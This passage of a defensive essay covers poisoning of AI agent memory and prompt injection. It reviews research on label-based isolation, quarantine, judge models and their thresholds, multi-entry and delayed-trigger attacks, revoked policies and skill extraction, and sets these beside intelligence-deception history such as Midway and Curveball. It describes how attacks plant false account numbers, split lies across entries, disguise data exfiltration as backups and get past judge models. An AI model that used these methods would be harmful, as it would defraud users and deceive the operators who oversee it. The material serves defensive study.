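Compartments can also divide a single task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels, one for each purpose of compartmentation. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

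FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model. Suppose a user asks the AI agent to read three emails and add any meetings requested in them to the calendar. The main model sees only a placeholder for each email. It asks a second model, which has no tools, whether there is a meeting request, and the software can restrict the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into another placeholder, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading the details. Before any action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels against the operator's rules.

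Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each design completed without an attack, and how many planted instructions succeeded in a separate test, excluding cases the researchers removed as misjudged.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
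| Ordinary AI agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The label checks stopped the attacks in both designs. Hiding the text reduced the number of tasks lost to the checks in three of the four settings, but FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Its travel score rose to 68% with o1, a more capable model, because o1 handled the placeholders better. Current models may do better, but they would not recover every task, because many of the banking tasks ask the AI agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid by design.

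CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates control from data. Lin and colleagues explain that it limits untrusted content's influence on which tools the AI agent uses and in what order. It labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks the label before a tool runs.

### When the memory is already poisoned

Both designs track the path from a prompt to an action within one session. The FIDES threat model assumes an attacker who tampers with data that tools fetch, and the software labels the data when it arrives. Suppose the AI agent reads an untrusted web page on Monday, saves a note about it, and retrieves the note from memory on Friday. If the store did not keep the label, the software has to give the note a new one.

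That new label may well be wrong. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers. In this release, any source that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If the agent's memory were unlabelled, a note saved from an untrusted page on Monday would count as trusted when the agent read it on Friday. This is why such designs gave no protection in Louck's tests.

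Saving the label with the note would close this gap but could block payments in many sessions. In Microsoft's release, once the main model has read one untrusted item, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a memory is untrusted and each search returns 15 entries at random. The chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. More than half of all sessions would then be unable to make a payment, although most of the untrusted entries might be harmless.

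An operator can avoid this by keeping separate stores for trusted and untrusted sources. The main model reads the trusted store directly and gets only placeholders from the untrusted one. This requires extra calls to a second model, and the main model has to work from summaries instead of the original text.

### Quarantine for unconfirmed entries

A system can also hold back a new entry until somebody confirms it. *memorywire* (2026) describes a review screen where a person approves or rejects stored entries, and each decision can affect only entries belonging to the AI agent that the session covers. Lin and colleagues mention a system in which people check every candidate memory before the agent may use it. Holding back a doubtful entry is better than deleting it, because a true report remains available if support for it arrives later.

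Quarantine has to control how the AI agent uses an entry, because a warning in the text isn't enough. Foreign Armies West marked some Canadian divisions as doubtful but left them on the map, where they still added to the apparent threat. Likewise, if an AI agent can read "unconfirmed: the supplier has a new account number" while preparing a payment, it may pay that account. Ordinary searches shouldn't return a quarantined entry, and only the component that checks it should be able to read it.

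### Who may look across the compartments

An attacker can exploit the division of records by user. If one sender plants the same false account number in forty users' stores, each AI agent sees only one plausible note. Only a component that can compare the stores could detect that all forty copies came from one sender. Like the Twenty Committee, that component needs broad access, so compromising it would do more damage than compromising any other part of the system.

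The safest version would be ordinary code that compares a few fields, such as sender, time and account number, and never interprets the text, so there would be no model to manipulate with planted instructions. The component could read from every store but write to none, and its only output would be a warning that quarantines an entry. This limits the damage if an attacker takes it over, though the attacker could still suppress warnings or flood the system with false ones.

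Some comparisons need a language model, such as recognising the same claim in different words. That model should have no tools and be restricted in what it can answer, as in FIDES. Text planted in the entries could still lead it to the wrong answer, and Costa and colleagues accept that an attacker can manipulate their second model's output. Its answer should therefore be used only to delay an action, never to authorise one.

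The people who supervise the comparison also need separate access. The review screen in *memorywire* uses one credential for everybody, so it can't separate one operator's access from another's. Its developers plan to give each reviewer an identity and a list of permitted AI agents.

Finally, new entries have to reach the component before other filters discard them. MemClaw rejects entries that closely resemble existing ones, and Margalit and colleagues found that this sometimes removed a contradictory entry before the software that looks for contradictions had processed it. A correction to an account number may differ from the false entry by only a few digits, so if the false entry arrived first, the filter could discard the correction as a duplicate.

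## Sceptical analysis and the cost of false alarms

Instead of simply accepting or rejecting a report he doubts, an analyst can list the other explanations for it, work out what each would lead him to expect, and look for evidence that distinguishes them. But an analyst who is quick to suspect that reports were planted will also reject genuine ones. A language model that judges the entries in an AI agent's memory will make the same mistake if it is equally quick to suspect planted entries.

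### A matrix for the Dutch radios

The best-known method for this comes from Richards Heuer, who wrote articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 and collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes how analysts often pick the explanation that seems most likely, find evidence that fits it, and stop, although most of that evidence would fit other explanations too. Heuer's remedy has eight steps, which SOE's staff in London could have applied to the captured Dutch radios in the summer of 1943.

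They would have begun by listing the possible explanations. An operator might be free and careful, free but careless about his security check, or under German control. Next they would have listed the evidence, including anything they had expected to see but had not. Then they would have put both lists into a matrix and filled it in one row at a time, asking how well each item of evidence fit each explanation. In this example, a plus means the item fits and a minus means it does not.

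| Evidence | Free and careful | Free but careless | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages use the right cipher | + | + | + |
| Operators report successful landings | + | + | + |
| True checks are missing | − | + | + |
| Messages contain no coding mistakes | − | − | + |
| An outside source reports eight arrests | − | − | + |

The cipher and the reported landings fit all three explanations, so in the fourth step the analyst removes them from the matrix and keeps them on a separate list. In the fifth step he reads down the columns and looks mainly at the minuses. Heuer gives the pluses little weight because an analyst can find many of them for almost any explanation.

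SOE blamed carelessness, which explains the missing checks, but a man who kept forgetting his check would be unlikely to encode every message perfectly. SOE's staff never faced this contradiction because they explained away each sign separately.

The sixth step is to ask how the conclusion would change if the most important items of evidence were wrong. The claim about coding mistakes comes from Leo Marks's memoir, and the source who reported the arrests might have been lying. Without these two items, the analyst can no longer use the matrix to distinguish carelessness from German control. He then reports how likely each explanation is, including the ones he doubts, and names future signs that would change his mind. For the Dutch radios, one such sign would have been a wrong answer to a personal question.

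The "controlled" column has no minuses, and against a competent enemy it seldom will. Heuer warns analysts not to reject deception merely because they see no evidence of it, since a good deceiver leaves little. He would treat it as unproven, not disproved, until a systematic search has found nothing. This advice is sensible, but it causes a problem for a method that favours the explanation with the fewest minuses. A skilled controller sends whatever a free operator would send, so "this source is controlled" can fit almost any evidence, and the method will judge a genuine source with one or two oddities to be controlled. To avoid that, the analyst also has to consider how common controlled sources are and what the enemy would have to sacrifice to carry out the deception.

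### Motive, opportunity and means

Heuer suggests asking whether the other side knows about the sources of the key evidence and could have manipulated them. The analyst then considers, as an enemy planner would, the motive, opportunity and means for a deception, along with its drawbacks and benefits. The analyst can also rate each item in the matrix by how easily someone could fake it. Later American checklists add the opponent's past practice.

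An AI agent might have two notes about a supplier. One, from an email, gives new bank details. The other, from the company's delivery records, says the supplier usually ships on Tuesdays. A thief has an obvious motive to fake the bank details, anyone who knows the email address has the opportunity, and the only means required is a plausible sentence. Fraudsters have used this trick for years. Hardly anybody would gain from faking the shipping day, and doing so would require access to the company's records.

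None of this shows that the bank details are false, because honest suppliers change banks too, but the operator can use it to decide which note to check by telephone. Asking what a deceiver would lose by releasing a record can reveal more about whether it is genuine. The Mincemeat letters gave away very little that could hurt the British, whereas a deceiver would be much more reluctant to hand over papers full of real secrets.

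### What the Japanese navy knew before Midway

In June 1942 the Japanese navy set out to capture Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, and to destroy the US fleet when it responded. The Americans had learned most of the plan from decrypted signals. Their carriers were waiting near the island and sank four Japanese carriers. To hide the American carriers' departure from the South Pacific, a seaplane tender and a cruiser had steamed around the Coral Sea exchanging the radio traffic of a carrier force. *A Priceless Advantage*, a 1993 US Department of Defense history by Frederick Parker, reports that Japanese analysts told Admiral Yamamoto that American carriers were still there.

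Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, asked whether Heuer's method could have exposed the ambush. They compared three possibilities: the Americans would be surprised and respond as Japan wanted, they would be surprised and stay away, or they would be waiting. The Japanese had considered all three, but never together and never against all the evidence. When somebody suggested during war games in early May that American carriers might appear on the flank, the umpire's rulings prevented effective planning for it.

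Of the 18 items in the matrix, ten fitted an ambush and seven did not. Nine fitted the response that Japan was counting on, and nine did not. One of the 18, a scout's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, came too late for the planners. Without it, the ambush has nine items for and seven against, and the expected response has nine for and eight against. The plan's main assumption therefore had no special support, though these counts aren't enough to identify the right answer.

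Stech and Elsässer got a much stronger result by estimating how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. They gave an ambush an initial probability of 9%. The evidence available in May raised it to 70%, and by 3 June it had reached 98%. Moving from 9% to 98% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 500. Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities behind that factor knowing how the battle ended. An analyst in Tokyo might have chosen probabilities that gave the same reports much less weight.

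Stech and Elsässer also warn that Heuer's original method can make analysts easier to deceive, because it doesn't direct them to ask how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas and infers a nuclear programme, forgetting that engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. This criticism is only partly fair, because Heuer's matrix makes the analyst compare each item with the rival explanations, which is nearly the same as asking that question. But his method leaves out how likely each explanation was before the evidence arrived.

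### The water message

An analyst can sometimes create the evidence he needs. American codebreakers in the Pacific believed from March 1942 that "AF" in Japanese signals meant Midway. Some of their colleagues in Washington thought it might mean Samoa, Hawaii or the US West Coast, or might not refer to a place at all. More signals of the same kind might not have settled the argument.

The codebreakers in Hawaii therefore arranged for Midway to announce by unencrypted radio that it was short of water. They sent the instruction by undersea cable so that the Japanese could not intercept it. On 22 May the Allied station in Melbourne published a decrypted Japanese report saying that the air unit at AF had enough water for only two weeks.

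The test worked so well because the Americans had chosen a detail that pointed to a single place. If AF had been Samoa, Japanese intelligence would have had almost no reason to report that AF was short of water. If no report had appeared, the Americans would have learned much less, since the Japanese might have missed the message. The Japanese had accepted a planted record.

Parker at first found no order for the message in the fleet's files and wrote that no direct evidence of the episode existed. After his history came out, he heard from Donald Showers, who had been a young ensign in the codebreakers' office, and he printed Showers's account in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. Showers credited the idea to Jasper Holmes, an officer who knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii. The evidence for the trick's origin is therefore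 people's memories, and Holmes's own book places the conversation at a different desk. The decrypt is better evidence, and its translators evidently knew nothing of the trick, because they asked Hawaii to check whether Midway's message was authentic.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, had ordered one carrier force back to Hawaii by 16 May and on 18 May told both to hurry, before he had the answer. A shorter account from the U.S. Department of Defense instead says he started planning the carriers' move once he had it. The message did more to end the dispute in Washington than to shape his decision.

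The test also checked only whether AF meant Midway. A Japanese staff faking the whole operation could still have used that code name for Midway. Nimitz had allowed for such deception on 16 May, when he wrote that he had a fairly good idea of Japanese intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale".

Nimitz had another check on his reasoning. General Delos Emmons, the army's commander in Hawaii, objected to defending Midway instead of Oahu. Partly to placate him, Nimitz told Captain James Steele to reassess all the intelligence and argue the opposite case at every opportunity. Steele never produced a good enough reason to change the plan. In Washington, by contrast, Admiral Richmond Turner, the head of naval war plans, tried to make the intelligence centres assume he was right about the command of Japan's northern forces unless their files showed otherwise.

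Stech and Elsässer suggest that the Japanese could have run an experiment too, by feinting towards New Guinea or Australia to see whether the American carriers appeared. The operator of an AI agent can similarly test a new bank account given for a supplier by sending an odd small sum, such as £1.37, then telephoning the supplier on a number already on file to ask how much arrived. If the account belongs to a thief, the supplier won't know the amount.

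### True reports that looked like deception

The American admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the force that Nimitz sent to defend Alaska and the Aleutian Islands, rejected accurate intelligence about the same Japanese operation. Nimitz gave him a detailed list of the Japanese ships coming his way and a preliminary timetable, then more precise timing and a plan of attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, Theobald treated all this as Japanese deception and refused to use it in his plans. The Japanese bombed Dutch Harbor on 3 and 4 June and then occupied two islands. Theobald had no carriers, so he might not have prevented this even if he had believed the reports.

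The Germans had similar doubts about Elyesa Bazna, whom they codenamed Cicero. He was valet to the British ambassador in neutral Turkey, and from October 1943 he photographed the ambassador's secret papers and sold the films to the SS intelligence service. The papers were genuine and included material on Allied conferences. But the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, suspected a British trap, and his rivalry with the SS service added to his distrust.

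His suspicion was reasonable at first. A valet with regular access to an ambassador's safe sounded too good to be true, and the British had both the motive and the means to invent one. But he should have grown less suspicious as the papers kept coming, because a trap would have required the British to give away real diplomatic secrets month after month. Most historians reject the claim by some later writers that the British did control Bazna. Fully believing the papers would not have saved the Germans from surprise in Normandy, since the papers did not reveal where the Allies would land.

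Stalin's mistake did far more harm. In June 1941 a Soviet source in the German air ministry reported that preparations for an attack on the Soviet Union were complete. Stalin wrote on the report that the man was a "disinformer", and Germany invaded five days later.

Stalin had some grounds for doubting the warnings of a German invasion. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so Winston Churchill's warning could have been an attempt to provoke fighting with Germany. Several earlier warnings had named dates that passed without an attack, and the Germans were spreading innocent explanations for the troops on the border. But Stalin was much more sceptical of the warnings than of the German explanations, and his suspicion of Britain made him easier for Germany to deceive.

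Distrusting every report equally would not have helped Stalin, because a reader who gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1 never changes his mind. Stalin already thought that Hitler would not start a war in the east before finishing with Britain, and he would have gone on thinking so. The enemy may also know what such a reader already believes.

### Experiments with analysts

Psychologists have tested whether Heuer's method improves judgement, with disappointing results. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published an experiment in which they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work without it. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and there were some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less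 accurate.

In a related 2018 comparison by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but those with no training in it gave slightly more accurate probabilities. A statistical correction improved accuracy much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combined the answers of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

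Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found no significant reduction in confirmation bias. A 2008 MITRE study by Paul Lehner and colleagues found a reduction, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Experienced analysts may already do some of what the matrix requires.

The 2018 and 2019 experiments by Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues gave analysts genuine evidence with a known statistical answer, so they don't show how well the method works when someone plants evidence. An analyst could still benefit from having to write down "this source is controlled" as a possibility. But the experiments give no reason to trust a conclusion more because the analyst used a matrix to reach it.

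### Louck's test of a judge at different thresholds

An operator can have a language model judge whether each stored entry is suspicious. This involves the same trade-off that the analysts in Berlin and Moscow faced, but researchers can measure it in the model's case.

Louck had a judge model score memory entries from 0 to 100 for how malicious they seemed, and tried six thresholds for blocking an action. The test used three models, 81 attacks with laundered records and 27 legitimate actions. A threshold of 100 blocked almost nothing, so the 55.6% attack success rate at that threshold approximates the rate without a judge. The table's last column is calculated from Louck's figures, assuming one action in 100 is an attempted attack.

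| Threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 178 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 66.7% | 127 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 14.8% | 40 |
| 50 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 33 |
| 75 | 25.9% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 55.6% | 0% | – |

At a threshold of 20, the judge reduces attack success by 37.1 percentage points and blocks 14.8% of legitimate actions. Among 10,000 actions, 100 are attacks and the judge prevents about 37 of them. It also blocks about 1,465 of the 9,900 legitimate actions:

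(9,900 × 0.148) / (100 × 0.371) ≈ 40

The ratio of legitimate actions blocked to attacks prevented depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one action in ten is an attack, the judge blocks about four legitimate actions for each attack it prevents. If one action in a thousand is an attack, it blocks about 400.

Forty false alarms may still be worth accepting to stop a large theft. If the user takes ten seconds to approve each payment, the total is under seven minutes. The false alarms do much more harm if the software blocks the payments outright, or if the user grows so tired of the prompts that he approves the fraudulent payment as well.

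The threshold of 75 looks best because it stops more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded and blocked no legitimate actions in the test. Lowering it to 20 prevents a few more attacks but blocks about 200 legitimate actions for each additional attack prevented. However, the test included only 27 legitimate actions, so the true rate of false alarms at 75 could still be about 12%. At that rate, the threshold of 75 would block about 40 legitimate actions per attack prevented.

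Louck argues that no threshold can work well because laundered entries and legitimate ones both look harmless. That is surely right for plain false facts such as Karunanidhi's 360, which all passed screening, but other attacks may be easier to judge. In a separate test of blatant and disguised attacks on eight models, adding a judge reduced the attacks' average success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%. Claude Opus 4.1 as judge stopped every attack with no loss of useful work, while GPT-5 flagged nothing. An operator who swaps models may therefore change the defence completely without noticing.

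### Entries that do harm together

A judge that reads one entry at a time can also miss a lie that an attacker has spread over several. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases of three kinds. In some, the attacker plants a single harmful entry, such as a false address for a company's server. In others, the attacker plants several entries that each look reasonable and mislead the AI agent only when it retrieves them together. In the rest, the attacker plants an instruction that matters only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address.

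The researchers ran the cases on ten language models with various defences. The table shows how often the AI agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries combined | Waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check for consistency before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Lower weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
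| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before saving are weak against both of the more complicated attacks. The consistency check's results support this, since it removed 89% of the successes from single entries but only 56% from combined entries and 64% from entries that wait. The judge's results support the conclusion only for combined entries, where it removed 57% of the successes, compared with about three-quarters for both single entries and entries that wait. An instruction to copy financial reports to a stranger at the end of the month looks suspicious long before then, so a competent judge can catch it early.

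Combined entries are the harder problem. To confirm that the combination caused the harm, the researchers removed all the planted fragments from what the AI agent had retrieved, and 89% of the bad answers became correct. However, the attack usually fails if the search misses a fragment. That probably explains why giving unreliable sources less weight worked so well against combined entries and hardly at all against single ones.

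These cases depend on combining statements to different degrees. In the paper's example, the attacker says that there are two server environments, and that the new one is faster and has a certain address. The statement about the address is false by itself, and the others only make it more persuasive. A clearer example of combination would resemble the Mincemeat letters, where von Roenne inferred that Sardinia was a target because one letter left a target unnamed and another contained a joke that hinted at it.

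A judge could look for such combinations by reading all the retrieved entries together just before the AI agent acts. It would also have access to the task, unlike a judge that checks entries when they are written. But it would have to run before every important action, and it could still misjudge the entries. A-MemGuard compares memories in this way, and in one test it flagged nearly half of the genuine ones.

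Without an attack, the judge in *MemPoison* lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. This result isn't directly comparable with the 14.8% of legitimate actions blocked in Louck's test, because the two tests used different kinds of honest material. Louck's legitimate actions resembled attacks because they relied on outside information, such as a new payment detail. False alarms will be rare in a test where the honest entries don't resemble attacks.

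### A second judge that checks the first

The judge is itself a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker can try to manipulate it through that text. Torres and colleagues, who used emails to plant false addresses and instructions, designed a policy with two judges to deal with this.

The first judge reads a proposed entry and gives it seven scores between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. Three cover the potential for harm, any sensitive information and the source. The other four ask whether the entry contradicts existing memories, gives an instruction, can be verified and has a clear future use. Ordinary code rejects the entry if the score for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it averages the scores for sensitivity and source into *C*, averages the last four into *N*, and computes

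*F* = 0.6*C* + 0.4*N*

The code rejects any entry with *F* below 0.4. Entries that pass go to the second judge, which receives the scores and details about the source and checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first judge. For example, full marks for safety on an unknown sender's instruction should raise suspicion.

A polite lie can still get through the formula. Suppose an unknown outsider emails a colleague's new address, and the first judge finds little potential for harm and scores the email 0.7. It gives 0.5 for sensitivity and 0 for the source, so *C* is 0.25. For the other four it gives 0.2, 1, 0.5 and 1, so *N* is 0.675. The total is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.42, just enough to pass, even with the lowest possible score for the source. These scores are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the first judge rates a changed address as something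 that could be dangerous.

In practice, the first judge usually did recognise it. With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy reduced the share of planted entries that reached memory from nearly all to about 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, still admitted 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that judges entries again when the AI agent retrieves them. With both checks in place, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. Without any defence, about 60% of planted entries took effect.

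The policy was also much better than PromptArmor, a detector of hidden instructions, at finding politely worded lies. PromptArmor caught 85% of the researchers' attack emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

For one of the five AI agents, the stricter settings lowered a score for answer quality by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely worsened the choice of tools. These figures don't show how many genuine entries the judges refused, because a lost entry affects the score only if a later question depends on it. The tests covered a simulated working week and 16 attack scenarios. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formula by intuition, and none of their attackers knew about the defence. An attacker who had the checklist could rewrite an email until a similar model gave it good scores.

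### Keeping the judge's doubts

A judge can give a graded opinion instead of a yes or no. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps this opinion attached to each entry for as long as the entry exists. After every task, a language model scores the work for success, supporting evidence, valid execution and usefulness in other tasks. A lesson from the task becomes active only if its average score is at least 0.70 and the judge's confidence is at least 0.60. The system rejects other lessons, holds them as provisional or stores them as warnings. When a score falls near the middle of the scale or scores on different criteria conflict, the model judges the same work twice more, once focusing on the evidence and once on the risks.

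The stored scores later affect which entries the AI agent retrieves and which of two conflicting entries is kept. In tests of four models on programming, command-line and web tasks, using the scores this way worked better than using the same judge once as a filter in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain over the best earlier memory system was 7.9 percentage points.

These tests involved honest mistakes and outdated lessons, but no attacker. A planted entry that deceives the judge would be stored with a high score and might later be chosen over a true entry that conflicts with it. Keeping the judge's opinion still helps an investigator find every entry that the same judge approved on similar grounds.

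## Repairing the file after a deception is found

Deleting a false record seldom repairs a file that people have been using. By the time someone discovers the deception, a clerk may have copied the record into a summary, an analyst may have counted it as support for another report, and a commander may have drawn a conclusion from both. The copy, the added support and the conclusion all remain after the deletion, much as fictitious units remained in German files.

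The best-documented case is American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war. Two Iraqi informants invented stories about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Nobody has shown that an enemy service sent them, so this was not a deception operation like Mincemeat, but the files needed the same kind of repair. A US presidential commission later traced how that repair failed.

### A fabrication notice without a recall

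One informant came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon, circulated a single report from him. In it, he said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors.

According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the CIA and a foreign service judged one defector a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002. In May, Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source is unreliable, but it did not recall his report. In July his claim began to reappear in assessments for policymakers. In one, analysts told senior officials that Iraq had transportable facilities "according to defectors", and he was one of the three defectors. His claim also went into the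 National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement on Iraqi weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell, whom nobody had told about the fabricator, relied on the same sources in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

Because the notice was about a man and analysts worked from reports, anyone who looked up mobile laboratories that summer could find the report without seeing the notice. The mistake probably did little damage by itself, since the CIA later concluded that sources connected with the INC had a minimal effect on the pre-war assessments. Nearly all the reports on mobile laboratories came from another informant.

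### The recall of Curveball's reports

That informant, codenamed Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, gives his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, following the television programme *60 Minutes*. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, but refused to let the Americans question him. Defense HUMINT did not try to check him, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and left checking to analysts.

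The October estimate attributed its judgement on mobile facilities to multiple sources. The table shows what became of them.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What went wrong | What happened to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | He invented them | The CIA recalled them in May 2004 |
| INC source | 1 | He was a fabricator | Analysts used it again two months after the notice |
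| Second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own story in October 2003 | Nobody had recalled or corrected it by March 2005 |
| Fourth source | 1 | He also proved problematic, but the details are secret | – |

A CIA official told the commission that without Curveball, the assessment had one other human source "but not much more". Readers of the estimate could not have worked this out from the words "multiple sources".

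The CIA received warnings about Curveball well before the war. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service said that parts of his behaviour were typical of a fabricator, though it still thought much of his reporting was true. That December a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on him. An analyst whose unit had already used his claims in the estimate argued the opposite and prevailed. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, said he also warned the agency's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy. Both denied it, and Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

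The CIA recalled Curveball's reports about fourteen months after the invasion. By then the reports had led to more false evidence. In May 2003 a CIA assessment described two captured trailers as probable weapons plants. Curveball picked out parts in photographs of the trailers that he said resembled the equipment he had described. Investigators in Iraq later found that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Anyone repairing the file therefore also had to withdraw the trailer assessment, although it looked like independent physical proof. British assessments of Iraq's production of biological agents also rested on reports of mobile facilities, and the CIA's recall could not by itself correct those assessments.

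In its letter to the president, the WMD Commission criticised the daily briefings for repeating questionable data and advised him to accept no important assessment unless the agencies explained exactly how they had reached it. An agency that can explain how it reached its assessments can also find the ones it has to withdraw when a source turns out to be lying.

### Revoked entries that AI agents still follow

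Many memory systems for AI agents keep outdated entries and mark them invalid, so that someone can later check what the memory contained at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops an AI agent from using the entry. They gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the policy's subject. One revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

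Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and Mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its usual filter. Both ranked it above the current policy every time. AI agents running on nine language models took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The mark showing that the policy was revoked was stored separately from its text, like the fabrication notice, and the models saw only the text. Telling them to ignore outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing they read showed which policy was outdated. When software removed revoked entries before the models saw them, the rate fell to zero.

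This filter works only if the system has marked the entry as revoked. When the researchers announced the change of policy in ordinary text, three of the five systems stored both policies and recorded no revocation in any of nine scenarios. Origin labels would not have helped, because the old policy came from the organisation itself.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. An early version inferred which entry was older from the order of the search results. On one system it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries when it can't determine which is older, and reports the conflict.

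### How often AI agents repair their own memory

In the revocation tests, somebody had already identified the bad entry. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find and remove one themselves. Its 310 cases cover coding, science, daily life and office work. In one example, a document gives a temporary payment instruction that expires on 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without the date and in July sends money to an obsolete account.

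The researchers ran every case in 24 configurations, combining two AI agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. Once a bad entry was in memory, they made two copies of the memory. The agent did an ordinary task with one copy, and with the other it received a standard repair prompt that did not identify the bad entry.

On average, the bad entry persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The AI agents retrieved it in 76.1% of cases and followed it in 53.7%, the largest drop between stages. In 50.3%, the attack succeeded completely, meaning that the agent also caused the intended harm.

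The next table shows how the repairs turned out in the poisoned cases. The last figure is 100% minus the sum of the others.

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Bad entry gone, all required good entries kept | 56.1% |
| Bad entry gone, some good entries lost | 30.2% |
| Bad entry still there, all required good entries kept | 6.4% |
| Bad entry still there, some good entries lost | 7.3% |

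The AI agents removed the bad entry in 86.3% of cases, but often damaged the rest of the memory. The test was strict, since losing one required entry counted as a failure. The researchers ran each case only once per configuration and used a language model as the judge, which agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

Results varied widely between configurations, as these figures for GPT-5.5 show.

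| Memory system | OpenClaw: attacks completed | OpenClaw: clean repairs | Hermes: attacks completed | Hermes: clean repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 57% | 88% | 60% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 86% | 61% | 62% |
| Mem0 with graph | 41% | 87% | 59% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 54% | 93% | 47% | 24% |

A-MEM had the best repair rate with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, even though it had the fewest successful attacks on Hermes. A memory system's resistance to attack therefore doesn't show how well an AI agent will repair it, so an operator has to test the agent and memory system together.

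Lowering a suspect entry's rank is less destructive than deleting it. Liu and colleagues' defence gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight. Each round of checks in which the entry looks suspicious multiplies its weight by e^(−λ). If λ were 0.5, the weight would fall from 1 to 0.61 after one such round and to 0.08 after five. An entry that later proves stable and useful regains its weight. The method cut the success of attacks with hidden triggers by over 95%, but it assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is poisoned.

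### Skills that outlast their source records

Some AI agents turn records of past tasks into reusable procedures called skills, which they store in a separate library. To test what happens when some of those records are planted, Ying, Wu and colleagues (*SkillJack*, 2026) wrote 65 records that disguised a harmful action as routine work, such as sending data outside the company and labeling it a backup. Two existing systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, then extracted skills from them.

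Deceptive content was harder to detect once it had been turned into skills. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. This was partly because the skills had harmless names and descriptions. In a sample of SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only the code and 10% when also given the names and descriptions. An investigator who deletes the bad records and then reads the skill library could therefore miss most of the skills made from them.

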